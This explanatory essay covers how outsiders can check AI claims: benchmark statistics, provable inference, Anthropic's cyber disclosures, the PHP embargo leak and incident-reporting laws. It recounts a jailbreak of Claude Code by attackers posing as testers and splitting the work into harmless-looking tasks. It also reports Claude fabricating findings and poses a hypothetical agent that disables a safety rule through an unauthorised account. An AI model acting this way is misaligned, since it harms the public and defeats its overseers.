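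### Which gaps chance can explain

A launch score and a re-test will differ somewhat by chance alone. Suppose a model has probability p of correctly answering a certain kind of question, and a test contains n such questions. Each answer, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and p.

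On a 300-question test with a true rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, which here is roughly 65% to 75%.

If two testers each draw their own 300 questions, both scores vary, so the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of a single score, about 3.7 points. Chance will produce a gap of more than 7 points only about one time in 20. That threshold is 8 points for true rates near 50% and 5 points for rates near 10% or 90%. Two tests of the same model on the same questions should agree more closely, because an unusually easy or hard selection affects both scores equally.

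Chance can't explain the gap between the two o3 scores. OpenAI's 25% on 180 problems had a standard error of about 3.2 points, and Epoch AI's 10% on 290 had one of about 1.8. The standard error of the gap is therefore about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is four times that, and one that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The calculation doesn't show whether the model, the harness, the budget or the choice of problems caused the gap.

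The formula fits ARC-AGI-3 less well because levels of the same game are related, so the test provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. Even if the test were worth only 50 independent questions, the standard error on GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% would be about 6.5 points, far too small to explain a gap of 30. GPT-6 Astra also scored 36 to 81 points higher with the adapter at each of the six reasoning levels. Claude's lead of about 9 points on the standard setup is less secure, because with 50 independent questions it would be only about one standard error.

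The formula gives an error of zero for a perfect score, which is wrong, because a model with a true accuracy of 99% would still get all 300 questions right about 5% of the time. Scores near the top of a test are also weak evidence of how much more a model could do. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so little remained to set an upper limit on its ability. The estimate was twice that for the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the interval was too wide to tell whether progress had sped up.

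More runs can reduce some of this uncertainty, but they cost money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is much safer than stopping when the score looks good, which would bias the result upwards.

### METR's reading of OpenAI's loss data

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported a measure of progress that outsiders couldn't have produced, because it required OpenAI's unreleased base models and a sample of its private code. A base model is what a company has after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower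 value means better prediction.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. The geometric mean of the probability q rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines that meet at a bend to the figures for 13 models. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

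This was a re-analysis of OpenAI's numbers. Anyone can repeat the fit, but METR did not measure the losses itself. A bent line has four adjustable quantities (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), which is a lot to estimate from about a dozen points. The acceleration is visible on the chart without a fit, but the exact ratio of 7.1 is less certain.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. thezvi thinks this unlikely but says OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The post also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how it divides text into tokens. That change happened long before 2026, so it can't have caused the bend. But if the newer tokens are longer and harder to predict, progress in the earlier years was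 faster than it looks, and the true ratio is below seven.

The sevenfold speedup also doesn't show that AI as a whole is now improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss therefore left out much of the progress before 2026.

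The analysis doesn't establish a cause either. OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though it said AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Outsiders would need records of the research to check this account.

Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test text, which it used with OpenAI's permission. That is close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and the two numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft also divides text into tokens the same way. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, and it also falls over time. Neither company re-measured OpenAI's models, so OpenAI is still the only source for its own figures.

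### A cyber result with a setup error

AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a company network it had simulated, and disclosed a fault in the test when it published the results on December 1, 2026. The network has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building the test and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

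GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

But a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models had begun "from a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models could do once partly inside a network, but does not show whether they could have got in from outside.

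Twelve successes out of 12 are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions was above about 78%, but they don't show what its rate would be on a corrected network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better. AISI plans to test future models from both the outside and inside positions.

The test was unrealistic in other ways too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards, a narrow goal, no security team responding to the attack and a network unlike that of most organisations. These conditions mostly made the task easier. But AISI said the models' abilities probably exceed what it reported, and Help Net Security notes that larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

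AISI was right to publish without waiting for a corrected test, because companies could start improving their defences and readers could see the limits of the result. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks, but cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. News reports were less careful. Mathur described the network as "weakly defended", and Engadget's headline used the fastest run's time of five hours, when the median was about 15 hours.

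### Proving which model answered

All these tests depend on the tester knowing which model is answering. Someone who uses a model over the internet usually has to take the provider's word for it. A company could secretly send the questions to a more expensive model to get a better score, as UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* points out. Outside reviewers of developers' risk reports have a similar problem if they can't confirm which model they are testing.

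On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem. The provider publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) without revealing them. It can then produce a proof for each reply showing that the committed model generated that reply. A customer or evaluator checks the proof against the fingerprint.

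Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking one. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but the measured overhead of running the model and producing proofs was 72 to 94 times that of ordinary use. An evaluator could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers after the test. If the provider had substituted another model for 10% of the answers, 29 randomly chosen proofs would give a 95% chance of detecting the substitution.

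Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the LMArena dispute. With published fingerprints, anyone could have confirmed that the leaderboard model differed from the downloadable one. A fingerprint of o3 from December 2024 would likewise have shown that OpenAI later released a different version. But such proofs wouldn't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, because the same model can produce both. They also can't show whether a model trained on the test questions or whether the grading was sound.

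The prototype isn't ready for ordinary evaluations. It uses a version of Maverick that calculates with whole numbers, while AI services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice of token at every position, so an exact check would have rejected honest answers. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

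## Security claims whose evidence was withheld

Benchmark testers can usually show readers most of what they did, but a company that has caught a hacking group or found a flaw in widely used software has a good reason to withhold the evidence, because attackers would read it too. Anthropic made two prominent announcements like this, in November 2025 and April 2026. The second gave outsiders much more to check, though they still had to take most of it on trust for months.

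### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described how hackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating its extent and banning accounts. It confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

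The campaign was new because people had apparently done so little of the work. Anthropic wrote that AI performed 80–90% of the campaign, with people needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points per target. In one example, Claude ran for one to four hours and its operator worked for two to ten minutes. The hackers had got Claude to help by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

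The percentage is hard to interpret. Anthropic's longer report gives it as a share of "tactical" work, estimated from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests. That leaves out the software that drove Claude, which people had to build first. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He also said that a person reviewed Claude's list of possible weak points before Claude tested them, and that the operation was "not fully automatic". The announcement had called it a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Both descriptions can be defended, but readers who saw only the announcement probably pictured far less human work than Klein described.

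Anthropic's announcement originally put the peak speed at thousands of requests per second. Within a day, on November 14, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds. Several requests a second is still too fast for a person to type, which supports the claim that software was sending them. The speed doesn't show how much Claude decided for itself, since an ordinary script can work that fast. Anthropic had detected the campaign almost two months before the announcement, so a deadline probably didn't cause the mistake. CyberScoop wrongly reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, when 30 was roughly the number of targets.

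Security researchers complained most about the missing evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the fingerprints of malicious files. Companies that report an attack often publish these traces, which warn other organisations and let them partly check the claim by searching their own records for matches. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had stepped in.

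Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but hadn't wanted to share them with the general public. There are decent reasons for this, since a public list would show attackers what Anthropic can see and might help to identify victims. If Beaumont is right that existing tools catch these techniques, defenders didn't lose much. Withholding the indicators mainly made Anthropic's claims harder to verify, because the public couldn't learn what the private recipients had found when they searched.

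The attribution to China had the same weakness. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he couldn't reveal. SC Media noted that no government agency had yet publicly backed the attribution. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had their own, and speculated that they wanted to be noticed.

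Anthropic did disclose some evidence that weakened its account. Claude had frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. The newsletter article *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* cited this as a reason to doubt that the hackers had stolen what Claude said they had. But Anthropic said its own investigation had validated the handful of break-ins, so that number presumably doesn't depend on Claude's reports. The campaign very likely happened much as Anthropic described, but nobody outside the company could test how autonomously Claude had acted, which was the claim that made the campaign news.

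### Mythos Preview and the unpatched flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would release only to selected companies and open-source developers because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" and that every leading browser and operating system had some. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to crash a program, steal data or take control of a machine. In the technical account published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that over 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so describing them would be irresponsible. They acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify.

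Anthropic was following coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the security field's standard form of staged disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers have a fixed period to write a patch and get it to users. The finder publishes the details once the patch is released or the deadline passes. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore the report indefinitely while users remained exposed without knowing it.

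Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw and generally waited another 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users had time to install it. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the limit to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, and the wait after a patch to 30 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Shorter limits make sense if other people with AI models can find the same flaws while maintainers are still fixing them.

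Maintainers had already patched a few of the Mythos flaws by April, so anyone could compare Anthropic's descriptions of these with the old code. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini and colleagues reported that the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they warned that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". OpenAI omitted this kind of context when it published its ten mathematical solutions that summer.

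The claim of "thousands" rested on 198 of the model's reports that expert contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The announcement left out that condition. Sampling error on the 89% is only about 4 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that Anthropic was sending its human reviewers the most severe bugs first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the model may have rated the others less accurately.

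### Committing to a document without showing it

Anthropic published 15 hashes, each computed from a private document, to make itself accountable for the flaws it couldn't describe. A hash is a short string of letters and digits computed from a document's contents by a fixed, public rule. Publishing it serves as a cryptographic commitment, because it ties the author to one exact text without revealing it.

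Suppose a prison inspector finds a faulty lock in the yard and can't say where it is until someone has repaired it. The inspector uses a toy rule that numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, and adds up the results.

YARD: (25 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (18 × 3) + (4 × 4) = 97

The inspector publishes only the number 97. After the repair, the inspector releases the word YARD, and anyone can apply the rule and check that it gives 97. If the inspector had released GATE instead, readers would have got 89 and noticed the switch.

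This rule is too weak for real use. CELL also gives 97, so the inspector could have switched to that word undetected. A prisoner could also work out the number for every likely word and see which ones match. Anthropic used SHA-3, a standard rule. Nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same SHA-3 hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file as long as the file is hard to guess. Short texts can be guessed, which is how someone recovered the title of Anthropic's unpublished cryptography paper from its hash overnight in November. A long report with the exact details of an unknown flaw is much harder to guess.

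Checking a real commitment takes about a minute. The reader downloads the released document, runs a free program that computes its hash, and compares the result with the hash published earlier. Changing a single character of the document produces a completely different hash. Anthropic later set up a public ledger of such hashes, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies what each document contains, including the affected project, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time.

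A match proves only that the document existed when Anthropic published the hash. Its contents could have been made up, since the inspector could have written YARD without testing any locks. The fault could also have been trivial, such as a squeaky hinge. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files behind their hashes "could be empty" for all a reader could tell. Even a genuine report of a serious flaw wouldn't show whether Claude or one of Anthropic's engineers found it.

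Anyone who saved the April post has good evidence that its hashes existed in April. But the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records (Anthropic, 2026) and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. A sceptic should use the day someone outside the company first saw the entry.

A dishonest claimant could also commit to many guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash and marking the entries it withdraws. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, so readers can compare the number Anthropic has revealed with the number it committed to.

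### What outsiders could test in April

The UK AI Security Institute had access to the model and ran its own tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that the model was roughly level with other leading models on isolated tasks and differed from them on long sequences of actions.

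Three completions in ten attempts are weak evidence by themselves, even though Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed none. If the two models were equally good and completed three of 20 attempts between them, Mythos Preview would have all three completions about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is more informative because it uses every run. In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

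The institute's networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The tests showed skill at breaking into purpose-built networks, but they gave little evidence for or against the claim that made headlines, that the world's operating systems and browsers contain thousands of unknown flaws.

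Some critics also questioned whether finding the flaws took a special model. TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds* mentions their view that huge computing power and a good workflow might explain the results better than unique reasoning. Once a flaw is public, anyone can test whether a special model was needed by giving the faulty code to a smaller one and checking whether it finds the problem.

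Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, because a tester who gives the model the right few lines of a huge program has already done most of the search. A model that calls all code unsafe would also pass, so the tester needs to include the patched version and count false alarms. A fairer test would give the smaller model the whole program without hints, and the same budget that Anthropic used. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which a test of finding flaws doesn't measure. In Anthropic's comparison on known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test setup left out some of the browser's defences.

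The critics still have a point about finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. If smaller models can find many of the flaws Mythos Preview found, it would be less exceptional at finding them than the announcement implied, even if Anthropic's count is correct.

### What the later releases confirmed

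In May, Anthropic opened a public dashboard that tracks how many flaws it has reported and how many have been patched. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. The November figures come from the dashboard itself.

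| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The basic claim that Claude was finding many real flaws has held up well. By November, the outside security firms that Anthropic hired had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94.2% of them to be real. Hundreds of patches also support the claim, and the maintainers who wrote them have no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

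The original claim, that *Mythos Preview* had found thousands of *high-severity* flaws by early April, is harder to confirm because the dashboard's figures cover all severity levels, all Claude models and seven more months of searching. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of each other.

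Severity is the weakest part of the claim. Garrity wrote in June that Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude rated its findings as more severe than outside reviewers did, which fits poorly with the 89% agreement in April. In early November the dashboard listed 95 public entries in the CVE system, the standard catalogue of software flaws, with 52 rated high or critical. Outsiders can therefore examine several dozen serious flaws in detail. There may well be thousands, but the evidence for that number still comes mostly from Anthropic's counts and the firms it pays.

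Garrity also found problems with the ledger. Nearly three weeks after its launch, it showed only 27 patched flaws, and Anthropic hadn't revealed ten others that were past the 90-day limit. The ledger also lacked the one flaw that the April announcement had identified by catalogue number, which Anthropic has since added. In several entries, the patch was older than Anthropic's report, so the maintainers may have found the problem independently. Another company, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. A hash can't reveal such an overlap because it shows only when Anthropic had a document.

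In mid-July the April post still showed its 15 original hashes without the documents behind them. This was consistent with Anthropic's promise to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic said in its May update that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check reports and to write and distribute patches. During the delay, someone else may find a flaw or leak it.

### PHP: a leak before the patches

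Around 70% of websites whose programming language is known run on PHP. In August 2026, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, found two flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. An AI model helped, though a person had decided where to look, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

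A flaw this widespread has to be shared with many people before publication. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes the usual arrangement, in which companies on an embargo list get early notice so they can have protections ready when the patch comes out. The arrangement isn't legally binding and depends on everyone keeping the flaw secret. The PHP team gave patches in advance to the organisations that package PHP for users and planned to release the patches publicly at 14:00 UTC on October 22.

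At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online. A consultant who was one of the first people to post the numbers later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The post contained no technical details, but it gave both flaws the maximum severity score of 10. TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact following major PHP flaw* (2026) reported that the security company watchTowr, which already knew about the flaws, confirmed they were real and repeated the score.

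The PHP team responded at 19:30, four and a half hours after the leak began. It published a notice with the correct severity score, 9.2, and moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on October 21, but did not explain how the flaws worked. This was a sensible first disclosure, because website owners could prepare to update and attackers learned little that was new. The organisations packaging the patches still had 18 and a half hours to finish.

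October 22 was the planned date until the leak changed it, according to the PHP Foundation's timeline, as summarised in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* incorrectly reported that the leaked post had also got the date wrong.

The new schedule didn't hold completely either. At about 20:00 on October 20, Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread. At 07:41 the next morning, Chainguard, a company that had received the patches in advance, released repaired software more than six hours early, which the PHP Foundation strongly criticised. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that attackers can compare a repaired program with the old one to find the flaw while everyone else is still waiting for a patch. Chainguard's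 chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several other researchers first and had made the fix available to everyone, not just customers. But most PHP users couldn't simply switch to Chainguard's version, so the early release added risk for them without much benefit.

But Chainguard didn't start the attacks. Amazon had recorded attempts on decoy servers from about 02:00 that morning, and one as early as October 17, three days before the leak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The embargo had probably failed before the public noticed, but it isn't clear how the October 17 attacker had learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website.

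The size of the threat was also disputed. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release and millions soon after it. Amazon warned that attackers were exploiting the flaws widely. But about three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts by then thought the threat had been overblown.

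That verdict may have been too early. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) later described attacks on Check Point's security gateways, dating back to October 30, in which intruders installed backdoors and destructive tools. Few break-ins also wouldn't prove that the warnings were exaggerated, because many organisations had patched their websites or taken them offline in response.

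## Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

In the PHP case, researchers and maintainers set their own timetable. Companies that train the largest AI models have less freedom after a serious incident, because California, New York and the European Union set reporting deadlines of between one and 15 days. The reports go to officials, and none of these rules requires a company to tell the public.

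### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
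- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

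This list is narrow because legislators cut it down to satisfy opponents. One concession, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), was to limit some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems and nobody is hurt, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer probably has to report it only if the damage is enormous or the deception category applies.

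Summaries of the law can be misleading. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* adds "loss of property" to the third category, which would make far more incidents reportable. The committee's opening summary starts the 15 days at the incident, but under the law they start when the incident is discovered, which could be months later.

The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to give a cause. If the developer learns more, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

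Members of the public can also submit reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but they can't read developers' reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, Cal OES will produce a yearly summary without names. A developer with revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller developers have the same duty but face no fine under SB 53.

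New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Gluck describes the act's definition of an incident as identical to California's, and a report must include the same four items, but the deadline is 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could delay its report by putting off a conclusion.

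New York's reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York also has a 24-hour deadline for warning of imminent danger, and the 72-hour report is still required after that warning. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reports are confidential here too, and the first anonymised summary is due in 2028. Updates are again optional, but DIGIT may consider requiring more information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

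### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is much broader than California's.

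The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The law firm Freshfields explains that the report is due immediately after the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 allows the provider to submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the cause.

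Article 73 has little practical effect yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models themselves. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show another way that they comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and gives the deadlines for a first report to the European AI Office: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period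 starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the known chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an interim report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The company can leave the root cause analysis for these later reports. The Code doesn't require the company to publish any of these reports.

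### One incident under all the rules

Suppose in 2028 a company sells cities a traffic-light system run by an agent built on its own frontier model. The company has signed the Code, and its customers include New York and a city in the EU. On day 0, the lights at a junction in the EU city turn green in both directions, and a cyclist is seriously hurt. The company hears about it the same day. The lights didn't follow the approved plan, but faulty wiring is as likely to be the cause as the agent.

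On day 4, logs show that the agent probably rewrote the plan, which it had no permission to do. The agent also controls the lights at 60 other junctions. On day 40, engineers reproduce the fault and confirm that the agent switched off a safety rule to shorten queues, using a maintenance account that the company had left open. The company closes the account and finishes its repairs on day 50.

The dates below assume that this counts as losing control of a model, a term that SB 53 doesn't define.

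| Latest date | Report | What it could truthfully say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 4, or as soon as possible after it | Article 73, first report | A cyclist was seriously hurt when the lights failed. Our system was probably involved, but we haven't ruled out a wiring fault. |
| Day 5 | 24-hour warning to a public safety authority | The agent may be able to change the lights at 60 other junctions. We advise switching them to fixed timings now. |
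| Day 7 | RAISE | We reasonably believe that our model changed the lights without permission and that a person was hurt as a result. The model was in use by a customer. |
| Day 19 | SB 53, if discovery was on day 4 | The same, with the results of any tests since then. We haven't confirmed the cause. |
| Day 19 | Code of Practice, first report | These are the events as we know them and the steps we have taken. We don't yet know why the agent acted as it did. |
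| Day 47 | Code of Practice, interim report | On day 40 we confirmed that the agent had used an open maintenance account to switch off a safety rule. |
| Day 110 | Code of Practice, final report | This is the full cause, with any near misses at other junctions and the repairs we made. |

SB 53's deadline is the least certain because the law doesn't define "discovering" an incident. A company could argue that it discovered the loss of control only when it confirmed the cause on day 40, which would move its deadline to day 55. New York's reasonable-belief rule leaves much less room for this argument. Under Article 73, the company would have to report by day 15 even if it had never found a probable link.

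No report is due on day 0, but a journalist might call. The company could say that it had "no evidence" the AI was at fault, which would be true but badly misleading, because nobody had looked yet. It would be better to say that the lights didn't follow the approved plan and the company doesn't know why. Even on day 7, saying "our AI caused the crash" would go too far. If the wiring had turned out to be faulty, the RAISE report in the table would still have been an honest account of what the company believed at the time.

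After day 40, the company has to give the confirmed cause to the European authorities but not to California or New York. Both states' files will permanently describe a probable cause unless the company amends its reports.

### Air accidents and cyberattacks

Aviation has used staged reports for decades. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the country investigating a serious accident issues a preliminary report within 30 days and tries to finish a final report within a year. The preliminary report normally gives the facts found so far without naming a cause. Government investigators write it, but under the AI rules the company describes its own incident.

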